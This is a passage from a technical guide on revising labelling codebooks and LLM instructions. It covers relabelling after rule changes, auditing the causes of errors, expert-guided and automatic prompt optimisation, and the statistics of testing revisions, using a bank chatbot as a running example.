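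Two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the clearer codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that weaker models have trouble applying longer, more complex instructions. A rule that settles an argument between two people at the bank could therefore make a small, cheap chatbot less accurate. The team should test the new wording on the model that will use it, and may need to give the model a shorter version than it gives the labellers.

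Labels can also become less accurate as agreement rises. If the codebook tells people to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear, they will agree more often, but some of those texts belong in the category. Nakamura and colleagues recommend keeping track of the unclear cases instead.

### Keeping labels usable when the rules change

Labellers should have an "unsure" option from the start. It keeps doubtful cases from becoming confident gold labels, and a cluster of unsure labels shows where the instruction needs a rule. The team can still report a score as a range, as Nakamura and colleagues do for the share of texts in a category. Suppose a labeller reads 50 of the chatbot's replies and marks 40 as correct, six as incorrect and four as unsure. Accuracy is 0.80 if all four unsure replies were incorrect and 0.88 if all four were correct. A wide range means the team needs clearer rules before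 it can learn much from the score.

Each label should carry the date, the labeller's name, a rationale if there is one, and the version of the instruction in force at the time. The version matters because a change to the instruction can make a label wrong even when the case stays the same. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) makes this point about models that classify records such as transactions under an explicit business rule. When someone revises the rule, records that depend on the revised part need rechecking, while many others stay correct. Storing the version lets the team find every label that predates a rule.

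After each rule change, the labeller should relabel all the old cases the rule covers, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is meant to catch unplanned changes in the labeller's judgement. For example, someone who has become more generous about tax questions may also have become more generous about pensions.

When people relabel an example, the screen should hide their old label, or they will repeat it to be consistent, as one EvalGen user did. It should also hide any label a model suggests, because suggestions can shift people's answers. Waiting a few weeks before relabelling helps, since people remember cases they saw the day before. Relabelling short texts takes a modest amount of work.

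The team can then calculate *self-agreement*, the share of cases that a person labelled the same way both times. It should do this separately for the cases the new rule covers and for the rest.

### A changed standard or carelessness

Suppose the bank's labeller was unsure how to treat questions about tax on savings, and labelled ten of 20 such questions "answer" and the other ten "refuse". The team then adds a rule that the chatbot should explain how tax applies to savings. A month after the first round, the labeller labels all 20 again, mixed in with 80 randomly chosen questions on other subjects.

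| Questions | Cases | Changed from "refuse" to "answer" | Changed from "answer" to "refuse" | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on savings | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Other subjects | 80 | 3 | 3 | 92.5% |
| All | 100 | 13 | 3 | 84% |

The separate rows suggest that the labeller was not careless, even though carelessness could produce the overall figure of 84 per cent. All ten changes on tax went in the direction the new rule requires. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all ten would have gone the same way only about once in 500 times. Because the standard changed, the team should replace the ten old labels. Otherwise, a chatbot that followed the new rule perfectly would appear to have ten regressions.

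The six changes on other subjects are evenly split, as one would expect from slips. If the labeller slips at random with probability $e$ in each round, the two labels will differ with probability $2e(1 - e)$. Setting this equal to 6/80 gives $e \approx 0.04$. The labeller thus breaks their own standard on about four questions in 100, so a chatbot that matched that standard exactly would agree with only about 96 per cent of the labels. This estimate is rough because, with only 80 cases, the true self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 97 per cent.

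An even split doesn't prove that the changes were mistakes. A person might have become stricter about insurance and more lenient about pensions, and the two shifts would cancel out. The labeller should reread the six questions and give a reason for each final label. If the reasons have nothing in common, the changes were probably mistakes. If several concern the same subject, the instruction may need a rule for that subject.

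The result would be more worrying if all six had moved from "refuse" to "answer". The labeller would then seem to have become more lenient on subjects where the written policy had not changed. The team would have to decide whether to write the more lenient policy down or ask the labeller to return to the old one. Until it decided, it should leave those six questions out of any score.

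## Finding the cause of an error and revising the instruction

Once the bank's team has labels it trusts, it can list the questions on which the chatbot and the labels disagree. The instruction doesn't cause every disagreement, so writing a new rule for each one would produce many useless or harmful rules.

### Four causes of a disagreement

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit to find the cause of an error before anyone edits the instruction. A reviewer reads the case, the relevant rules, the gold label and the model's label, and asks whether the written rules determine how the case should be labeled.

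| Cause | How to recognise it | Response | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The rules clearly support the gold label | Leave the wording alone and work on the model | The instruction says to answer questions about overdrafts, and the chatbot refuses one |
| Wrong gold label | The rules clearly support the model, or near-identical cases have different labels | Correct the label | A labeller marked a football question "answer" by mistake |
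| Defective wording | The rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but their purpose settles the case | Rewrite the rule | One line says to answer questions about credit, and another says to decline questions about jobs |
| Unsettled question | Neither the rules nor their purpose settle the case | Ask whoever is responsible for the policy | Nobody has decided whether the chatbot should discuss cryptocurrency |

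An instruction needs rewriting only when its wording is defective. Rewording a correct rule to match a wrong label raises the score but makes the instruction worse. An unsettled question may eventually lead to a new rule, but adding one changes the policy, so someone with the authority to change policy should do it.

Nobody can review every error in a large project. Tai and Li first calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category on a development set, a set of labelled cases used to find problems. They pick out a category if it has clearly the lowest F1 or the widest gap between precision and recall, and check which other categories the model assigns its cases to. They then read five errors of each main kind, or up to ten if the cause is unclear. They revise an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the errors they read.

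### Two edits to a codebook on political violence

One of the audited codebooks sorts short news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, including "Other". Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, labelled 573 reports using the codebook's original text. It did worst on Other, with an F1 of 0.404. It correctly labelled only 42 per cent of the reports that belonged in that category and labelled another 30 per cent as Assassination.

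Tai and Li found defects in the entries for both Other and Assassination. The entry for Other mostly described what the category was not. The definition of Assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification below it also covered any body with bullet wounds or marks of torture. A model that followed the clarification would treat an unexplained killing as an assassination.

| Entry | Original rule | Revised rule |
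|---|---|---|
| Other | Use for incidents that are hard to categorise, have an unclear source of violence or don't fit elsewhere | Use only if the report says too little about attacker and target to choose a category, or if the event falls outside every category, such as an accidental explosion. Never use as a default when another category plausibly applies |
| Assassination | Use when a body has bullet wounds or other marks of violence | Use for such a body only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. Otherwise use Other |

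They made one edit at a time and tested each version on 1,045 held-out reports.

| F1 on held-out reports | Original | New rule for Other | Both new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

With both edits, the model found 53 of the 100 reports that belonged in Other, up from 42. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in F1 runs from 0.031 to 0.185, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. For the first edit alone, the interval includes zero.

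After the first edit, the model found 75 of 100 riots, up from 66, although nobody had edited the codebook's entry for Riot. Each report gets one label, so a riot that the model wrongly puts in Other counts against both categories. The new text for Other also added a rule about riots to the codebook: a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political.

Although the average stayed flat, recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, a loss of about six of the 78 reports. Tai and Li had reviewed this category and left it alone because its gold labels looked inconsistent. Some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts were labelled as attacks on civilians, while near-identical reports were labelled as attacks on combatants. It is hard to tell whether the model got worse at labelling these reports or just agreed less often with unreliable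 labels.

Because F1 depends on the gold labels, Tai and Li suggest a stronger test, in which people apply the old and new codebooks independently.

### A rule that helped one model and hurt another

The second codebook covers what national leaders say after European Council summits, where the heads of EU governments meet. A statement can claim credit for the speaker's own government, share credit with others, shift blame, or only describe events. Tai and Li cite evidence that the original project's trained coders agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders using the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The original coders probably shared some understanding that the codebook doesn't include.

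One clarification treated any statement that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, although the guidance elsewhere allowed credit for future actions. Based on Llama's errors, Tai and Li added that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. They derived a second rule, the joint-credit rule, from the errors of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model. Under this rule, a statement shares credit if it credits both the speaker's government and the EU for the same outcome. The table shows how F1 on 321 held-out statements changed when they added the first rule and then the second.

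| New rule | Sharing credit, Llama | Sharing credit, Gemma | Average of four categories, Llama | Average of four categories, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future credit, from Llama's errors | +0.064 | −0.006 | +0.029 | −0.004 |
| Joint credit, from Gemma's errors | −0.029 | +0.044 | −0.035 | +0.018 |

Gemma tended to label joint credit as a leader claiming credit alone, and the new rule counteracted this. Llama didn't have this tendency. It applied the rule too broadly and began to label shared credit where there was none.

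On the 172 statements in the development set, the joint-credit rule raised Llama's average by 0.024 and lowered Gemma's by 0.030. On the held-out data, it lowered Llama's average and raised Gemma's, so the development set would have misled anyone using it to choose a model for the rule. These differences are small enough to warrant some caution, although the confidence interval for Llama's held-out drop (0.013 to 0.061) excludes zero.

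The joint-credit rule also shows that fixing an instruction can be hard to distinguish from making policy. The original codebook had no guidance on joint credit, so the new rule arguably settled an open policy question. At the bank, two people should independently classify the cause of each error and take any disagreements to whoever is responsible for the policy.

### What to ask experts for

When an instruction's wording causes an error, the team still has to decide who rewrites it and what the experts contribute. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, published in September 2026, compares three ways of using an expert's time. Its two education experts had an initial codebook for labelling tutors' remarks by January 2026. They refined it until July, annotating separately and meeting every week to settle disagreements. The researchers then returned to the January version and revised it with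 the same experts' help. In each method, the experts' work focused on 12 labels, of which four had caused high disagreement among six models, four medium and four low.

In the first method, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, drafted new codebook entries from the disagreements, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them. In another, it turned the disagreements into six questions per label, such as what must be present for the label to apply and how to tell the label from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the transcripts. In the last, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks in context and wrote a rationale for each. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook from the answers or the rationales.

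The researchers tested every version on 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled between January and July. The table includes the best-scoring version of each method. Its last column gives the weighted F1 for the ten labels on which the models had differed most.

| Codebook | Hours per expert | Labels open to revision | Accuracy | F1, hardest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version, January | – | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
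| Revised by the LLM alone | 0 | 30 | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Experts edited drafts | 0.9 | 30 | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 | 25 | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Experts labelled with rationales | 2.8 | 24 | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own revision, July | about 300 | 30 | 57.8% | 0.429 |

The 300 hours are each expert's rough estimate for the entire project, including all the annotation, so they aren't directly comparable with the other times.

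Editing drafts was hardly better than leaving the experts out. When two labels could fit a remark, the LLM has to guess which one the experts would choose, so its draft may look reasonable but put the boundary between the labels in the wrong place. The experts also spent less than a third as long on this method as on either of the others, so less effort may explain some of the poor result.

Accuracy depended on how the LLM used the answers. It was 55.2 per cent when the LLM received them with the original disputed remarks, 58.0 per cent when it received them with a summary of the recurring ambiguities, and 60.5 per cent when it could also revise other labels that the answers mentioned. Both experts rated the questions seven out of seven for mental effort, compared with an average of 3.5 for labelling with rationales. They also gave the questions the maximum rating for raising distinctions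 they hadn't considered. A team still working out what its categories mean may find the questions worth the extra effort.

The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, partly because both experts did the tasks in the same order, one to two weeks apart. They edited drafts first, then answered questions, and labelled with rationales last, by which time they had practised explaining their distinctions to an LLM. They had also supplied the gold labels used in the test. This suits a codebook meant to capture their judgement, but their new labels and rationales were bound to resemble the gold labels, and other experts might disagree with both.

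The study's main claim, that the method shortens months of revision to days, goes beyond the evidence. The experts wrote their rationales in three hours, but they had already spent six months discussing the same categories and drew on what they had learned. To show that three hours can replace six months, the researchers would need to test the method with experts new to the material.

The July codebook also had two disadvantages in this comparison. The experts never revisited an agreed label, so the test scored the final rules partly against decisions made under earlier rules. They had also developed the codebook through their own annotation and discussion, while the version based on rationales was written by an LLM for other LLMs to follow. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also rewritten the July codebook, the comparison would show how much of the gain came from the rationales and how much from the writing.

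Even so, the difference between the three methods is large, which makes sense because people often find it easier to judge a concrete case and give a reason than to spot what is wrong with a plausible paragraph. The bank should have an LLM write the first draft of the rule, and ask its specialists to label disputed questions and explain their labels.

### How automatic optimisers turn errors into text

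An automatic optimiser drafts and selects revisions without an expert reading the cases. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a program runs the current prompt on training cases and collects the wrong answers. An LLM receives the prompt with these failures and writes several revised prompts. The program scores them on separate validation cases, keeps the best and repeats up to three times. It uses a third set of cases only for the final score.

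TextGrad and an earlier method, APO, rewrite a prompt in two steps. One LLM call generates a criticism of the failed outputs and explains how the prompt should change, and a second call revises the prompt. The criticism is called a *textual gradient*, by analogy with the numerical gradient used to adjust a model's weights during training. The analogy is loose because following the criticism may not reduce the error. DSPy, the library that He and colleagues tried on their participants' prompts, offers several optimisers, including MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

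*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows the LLM the steps the system took on a small batch of cases, the score, and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria. The LLM works out which part of the prompt caused the errors and proposes a revision. GEPA scores the new prompt on a larger selection set only if it beats the old one on the same batch. Written feedback can include a person's explanation of a rating, so the bank could pass its labellers' rationales directly to GEPA.

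GEPA doesn't always build on the prompt with the highest average score. Suppose the bank tests three versions of its instruction on four questions, scoring each response 1 if it's correct and 0 if it's wrong.

| Version | Savings | Mortgages | Credit scores | Football | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

GEPA discards A, because B does at least as well on every question and better on one. It keeps C, the only version that handles the football question. B is now the best version on three questions and C on one, so GEPA picks B to revise next with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. An optimiser that always revised the version with the highest average score would never return to C, and might lose the one rule that stops the chatbot discussing football.

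Across six tasks, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by over 10 per cent. It also beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by an average of 6 per cent while running the system up to 35 times less often.

An optimiser improves whatever the metric measures, but a prompt usually contains other requirements. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran a preregistered test of GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. On questions that required information from several documents, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, but the share of responses with valid citations, which the metric did not measure, fell by 11 to 42 points.

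The loss of citations that accompanied the gain in accuracy came mainly from the experiment's limit of 200 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. The optimisers' new prompts led the model to reason at length before it gave its answer in the required format, so between 14 and 47 per cent of responses were cut off before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in content fell below one point and accuracy rose further. Tai and Li kept the model's settings fixed, so none of their four causes covers this kind of failure. A team should check for cut-off or badly formatted responses before it looks for faults in the wording.

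Gains from optimisation may also disappear when a prompt is reused for another task or model, according to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026). If the original prompt already works well, there may be nothing to gain. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that answered 97.4 per cent of a set of science questions correctly with its original prompt and examples. The optimiser added a clause about the answer format, which apparently confused the model and made its answers worse.

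### Optimising without gold labels

The tutoring researchers first tried to revise the January codebook without experts. They adapted two methods, APO and SPO, the second of which uses an LLM to judge the outputs. Instead of gold labels, they gave both methods remarks that the models had labelled the same way, and treated the shared label as correct. On 586 remarks, the unrevised codebook scored 55.0 per cent, APO's revision 51.2 per cent and SPO's 48.7 per cent.

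This is probably because the optimisers had no information about what the experts wanted. Models that agree may share a mistake, and a codebook fitted to their agreement will repeat it. When the models disagree, their votes show that a boundary is unclear but not where it should be. APO's deficit is only about 22 remarks, and the experiment tested only two particular adaptations, so it doesn't prove that optimisation without gold labels always fails.

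Another of the researchers' experiments supports the same conclusion. They took 336 remarks on which the two experts had initially disagreed and had two copies of GPT-4o debate the correct label, each starting from a different expert's choice. The outcome matched the experts' eventual decision 52.1 per cent of the time. Choosing between the two labels at random would have done about as well, provided the experts usually settled on one of them. The experts had the information needed to resolve their disagreements, and more discussion between models did not produce it.

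### One failure is weak evidence for a rule

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe how optimised prompts fill up with patches for single cases. For a task that involves counting objects, a broad rule would be to list every item before counting. A narrow rule would be to count tomatoes as vegetables when the input mentions tomatoes. The narrow rule fixes a training case and then takes up space in every other case. Fu and colleagues define the *representational inefficiency* of a prompt $p$ as

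$$I(p) = C(p)\,(1 - \bar{s}(p))$$

where $C(p)$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules, meaning how relevant each rule is across the inputs, from 0 to 1. If the bank's instruction has 200 tokens and an average scope of 0.6, its inefficiency is 80. If a year of patches brings it to 500 tokens with an average scope of 0.2, the figure rises to 400.

Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg has an LLM judge whether an edit narrowed the rules. It sorts proposed corrections into general rules, case patches and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also counts how often each correction recurs, because frequent corrections are more likely to be general. On harder or altered versions of the training tasks, TextReg's prompts were up to 11.8 per cent more accurate than TextGrad's.

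Some narrow rules should still stay in the instruction, such as the bank's ban on naming competitors, which matters for very few questions.

People often revise an instruction too broadly. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* cites a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, in which people without AI expertise tended to over-generalise from single failures. After the chatbot refused to answer the credit-score question, someone at the bank might write "answer any question that mentions money", which would also lead the chatbot to help customers negotiate their salaries. A rule limited to job applicants who ask about credit scores would be too narrow, because tenants ask about them too.

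A single case can't show how broadly a rule should apply. Lee and Kahng's neighbourhood probing helps by generating similar cases, and Tai and Li's audit requires the same defect in most of the errors reviewed. If the team has only one example and the failure does little harm, it can add the case to the test set and wait for another. If the failure could cost a customer money, the team should write the rule now and make up cases on both sides of its boundary.

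### Choosing between prompts

In Li and Klinger's iPrOp, the user chooses between prompts instead of writing one. The user uploads labelled texts and describes the task. An LLM paraphrases the description, and the user compares two prompts at a time. For each prompt, iPrOp shows the wording, the model's labels for a few texts, its explanations, and an F1 score from another sample. The prompt the user prefers becomes the basis for the next round. The user can therefore consider things the score doesn't measure, such as whether colleagues will understand the prompt.

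Li and Klinger tested the procedure on three collections of texts labelled by emotion, but a program stood in for the user and always picked the prompt with the higher F1. Scores generally rose over 15 rounds. This shows that paraphrases differ enough for selection to help, but it doesn't show whether people choose well or whether the explanations help them. Paraphrasing is also the wrong remedy for most of the errors in Tai and Li's audit. If the instruction lacks a rule about joint credit, a rephrased version will usually lack it too.

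### Enforcing corrections as constraints

A rule in a prompt is only a request, and the model may ignore it. Attune, the scoring system that Chopra and colleagues built, turns some of the user's corrections into constraints that the final scores must satisfy. An LLM first compares records in pairs, for example to decide which of two patients is more badly injured. The system then looks for scores that contradict as few of these comparisons as possible. If the LLM judged patient $A$ to be worse than patient $B$, their scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ must satisfy

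$$s_A - s_B \geq 1 - Mv$$

where $v$ is 0 or 1 and $M$ is the number of points on the scale. When $v = 0$, $A$ must have the higher score. When $v = 1$, the requirement no longer has any force, but the contradiction adds a penalty. On a four-point scale, it would demand only that $A$ score no more than three points below $B$, which is always true.

The user's corrections can be hard or soft constraints. If a clinician drags a patient to a score of 3, that is a hard constraint, and the patient's score is 3 whatever the comparisons imply. A rule that only unresponsive patients may score 4 is also hard. It fixes every unresponsive patient at 4 and limits everyone else to scores from 1 to 3. A preferred overall distribution is a soft constraint, and the system follows it as closely as the other requirements allow. Users can also add or delete criteria.

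Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with prompts given the same feedback. They used GEPA to optimise these prompts from examples or a target distribution. The table gives the share of records for which each method's score exactly matched the experts'.

| Task | Method | No feedback | Examples | Target distribution | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury severity | Prompt | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
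| Injury severity | Attune | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Essay quality | Prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Essay quality | Attune | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Product relevance | Prompt | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Product relevance | Attune | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Attune was more accurate than the prompt in every column, including the one without feedback. On injury severity, its lead was largest before anyone gave feedback, and the prompt gained more than Attune from all three kinds of feedback. Constraints did help on the other two tasks, where Attune improved more than the prompt. The results are therefore at least as strong evidence for comparing records in pairs as for using constraints. The examples also guarantee correct scores for the records they fix, and with only 86 patients, fixing four of them could explain much of Attune's three-point gain from examples.

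Eight specialists in fields such as medicine and law then tried Attune and rated their sense of control four out of five on average. An emergency surgeon wanted rules that depended on context, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points. Their requests suggest that one form of rule won't suit every field.

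Constraints of this kind suit a fixed collection of records. The bank's chatbot writes new replies all day, so most of its policy has to stay in the instruction.

### When to change examples or weights instead

Some policies are easier to show with examples than to describe. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a moderation system stores earlier decisions as precedents and judges each new post by a vote among those that are similar enough to it. Moderators change the policy by relabeling precedents, without changing the models. This should confine the effect to similar posts, whereas new wording in a prompt can change decisions about unrelated ones. But somebody has to find every precedent that the new policy affects, and users have no single text where they can read the rules.

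Fine-tuning makes sense when the rules are clear, the model keeps breaking them and the team has plenty of reliable labels. Tai and Li compared Mistral 7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on labelled reports, with Llama, a much larger model that used their revised codebook. On the 573 development reports, Mistral had the higher weighted F1, 0.784 against 0.748, but in the Other category it scored 0.232 and Llama scored 0.569. Tai and Li had studied these reports before revising the codebook, which favours Llama, but Llama scored 0.404 in that category even with the original codebook.

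The fine-tuned model scored 0.805 on government attacks on civilians, the category whose gold labels Tai and Li considered inconsistent, while Llama scored 0.556. If the labels were largely arbitrary, no model should have predicted them so well. The original coders may have followed a convention that the model learned from the fine-tuning examples but that a reviewer could not see in a handful of cases. A team should consult the people who labeled a category before dismissing their labels as errors.

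Other comparisons don't show whether changing a model's weights or its prompt helps more. In Šuppa and Kopčan's study, fine-tuning on labels closed more of the gap to published methods than a search over prompts did, while GEPA's prompts outperformed reinforcement learning with GRPO on average. The two comparisons used different tasks and training methods. Fine-tuning can teach a model hundreds of labelling decisions that nobody has put into words, whereas GRPO learns from a score for each attempt and usually needs thousands of attempts.

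A loop can also retrain its models in every round. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model summarises a post and another judges the summary against the policy. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards for training the summariser, and the judge is then trained on the improved summaries. Because the changes are in the weights, a moderator can't read them or undo one at a time. Most teams are better off fixing the wording of the instruction before they retrain. If people label data under a defective rule, a model trained on those labels will learn the rule's defect, which is much harder to find in the weights than in the wording.

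### How platforms revise moderation policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents moderation models that take the policy as input each time they classify a post, so a platform can change its policy without the retraining that trained classifiers need. A developer writes a policy, reads the model's reasoning and decisions, edits the policy and runs the model again, a process OpenAI calls "policy iteration".

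Editing the policy is now quick, but the models don't apply it perfectly. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger model received several policies at once and matched the gold labels for all of them on 46.3 per cent of texts, and the smaller one did so on 43.6 per cent. Both did better than the much larger gpt-5-thinking. The test is strict, since a model that was right 82.5 per cent of the time on each of four policies, with independent errors, would also score about 46 per cent. Still, with error rates like these, a team that rewrites its policy after every wrong decision will often rewrite sound rules.

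OpenAI has also published teen safety policies as prompts that developers can adapt. Outside organisations, including Common Sense Media, helped decide what the policies should cover and refine the difficult cases for testing them. An LLM can also write a first draft. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that starts from a one-sentence description, searches the web for missing rules and organises them into a policy. In several subject areas, moderation kept much of the benefit of expert-written sections when the system's sections replaced them. These drafts could save a new team time, but they contain other people's rules, and the team still has to decide which ones it wants.

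Better definitions do little to fix some errors. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined how moderation systems treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Only systems that received their policy in a prompt could be steered at all, and even in those, adding explicit definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. A moderator who reads only the new explanations could easily conclude that the revision had worked.

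Platforms also face problems that rewording an instruction can't fix. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of what a community values. An appeal can reveal that the written rule is clear and the model followed it, but the community no longer agrees with the rule. Tai and Li's audit would either count such a case as a wrong gold label or not detect an error, so a platform needs a way for users to challenge the rule itself.

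## Testing a revision

The bank's team has drafted a new rule and must decide whether to release it. The team can test the rule on two sets of labelled questions, the growing test set and the 50 random customer questions it held out.

### Known failures and the error rate in use

The growing test set works well for catching regressions. The team can read each one and either narrow the rule or accept the loss. The team should first run the old instruction twice, because some of the model's replies change between runs even when the instruction hasn't changed. If the test finds no regressions, that shows only that the revision broke nothing the team already knew about.

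Many of the cases in this set were added because they failed, so the share of correct replies on it is a poor estimate of how often customers get a correct reply. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) found that more than half the test cases people collected with the full system had failed at least once. The score also falls whenever someone adds new failures, so two versions can be compared only on the same cases.

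A revision can do very well on such a set and still make the chatbot worse. Suppose 2 per cent of customers' questions are hard and the chatbot gets all of them wrong, while it gets all the ordinary ones right. A revision fixes 60 per cent of the hard questions and breaks 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. For every 10,000 questions, the result is:

| Questions | Number | Wrong before | Fixed | Broken | Wrong after |
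|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 200 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 0 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |

The revision gains 1.2 percentage points and loses almost 2, so accuracy falls from 98.0 to 97.2 per cent. Suppose the team's test set has 80 hard questions and 20 ordinary ones. On that set, the number of correct replies rises from 20 to about 68. There is a 67 per cent chance that the revision breaks none of the replies to the 20 ordinary questions, in which case the team sees 48 replies fixed and none broken.

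Reweighting corrects the proportions. The team calculates accuracy separately for each group of questions and multiplies it by the group's share of traffic:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g a_g = 0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.972$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of traffic and $a_g$ is the accuracy for group $g$. The team needs a random sample of traffic or its logs to estimate the shares, and the ordinary questions must be typical of ordinary traffic. The team also needs many more than 20 ordinary questions. With 20, each one represents 4.9 per cent of traffic, so the estimate is 99.2 per cent if the revision breaks none of them and 94.3 per cent if it breaks one.

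A random sample needs no reweighting, but a sample of 50 contains only one hard question on average, and one ordinary question that breaks.

### How much 50 cases can show

If the chatbot gets 70 per cent of 50 random cases right, the standard error (the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} = 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent. If the team tested two such versions on separate sets of 50, the difference between them would have a standard error of 9.2 points. Published work often leaves this uncertainty out. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

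Testing both versions on the same cases gives a more precise comparison. In an appendix on sample size, Tai and Li count the cases that a revision fixes, $d_+$, and those it breaks, $d_-$. For $n$ cases, the gain $\Delta$ and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{d_+ - d_-}{n}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - \Delta^2}{n}}, \qquad p_d = \frac{d_+ + d_-}{n}$$

The table applies this to 50 cases. The last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if each changed case were equally likely to go either way.

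| Fixed | Broken | Gain | Standard error | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 points | 3.8 points | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 points | 4.8 points | 0.22 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 points | 7.9 points | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 points | 4.6 points | 0.03 |

The first three revisions have the same gain, but the third is much weaker evidence of improvement and gives wrong answers to six customers' questions that were answered correctly before. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found similar mixes of fixed and broken answers when an optimiser revised prompts for five benchmarks. On a legal task with 49 test questions, one revised prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so 17 changes appeared as a net loss of one. The optimiser revised prompts separately for six general-knowledge subjects, and the final prompts together fixed 31 answers and broke 23. Other revisions were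 much cleaner, such as one on a privacy task that fixed ten answers out of 38 and broke none.

For planning, Tai and Li suggest a test large enough to contain about eight affected cases. If a problem affects a proportion $p$ of cases, the test needs roughly $8/p$ cases in total. If every change goes in the same direction, a test of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. To detect a revision that breaks 2 per cent of ordinary questions, the bank would need about 400 ordinary questions.

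Detecting the net loss in the earlier example is harder because the repairs partly offset the damage. By the same reasoning, it would take about 4,300 random questions. The team can run both versions on these questions before labelling any, then label only the 136 or so on which their decisions differ. The chatbot either answers or refuses, so when both versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong. This works for any instruction that sorts cases into fixed categories, but not for the wording of free-text replies, which changes almost every time.

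### Choosing the best of ten versions

Teams often write several versions of the instructions and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the team scores each on 50 cases. Each score then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or ten points, too high, so the chosen version will appear about 80 per cent accurate.

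The versions usually share most of their wording, so they tend to fail on the same cases. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two versions' results on the same case, the bias is approximately

$$1.54\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With independent errors, any two versions would differ on about 21 of the 50 cases. If they differ on only about four, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the bias falls to 4.5 points. If all ten versions fail on the same cases, their scores are identical and choosing the highest adds no bias. Using more cases also reduces the bias, to about three points with 500 cases and independent errors.

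Recent experiments with automatic optimisers show biases of this size. In one test in *SPLICE* (2026), a study of prompt search, the winning prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on the cases used to choose it, but by 0.1 points on the test cases. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), nine prompts scored on average 9.4 points lower on new cases than on the selection cases. The prompt with the highest selection score, 87.2 per cent, scored 75.5 per cent on new cases, below the median.

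Selection can also exaggerate a real gain. Mitra and Mahmud's revised prompts improved by an average of 7.9 points on the selection cases and 5.2 on the test cases, although three of the 12 that had improved on the selection cases did worse on the test cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt using 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The score on those 500 rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear gain but smaller than on the 24.

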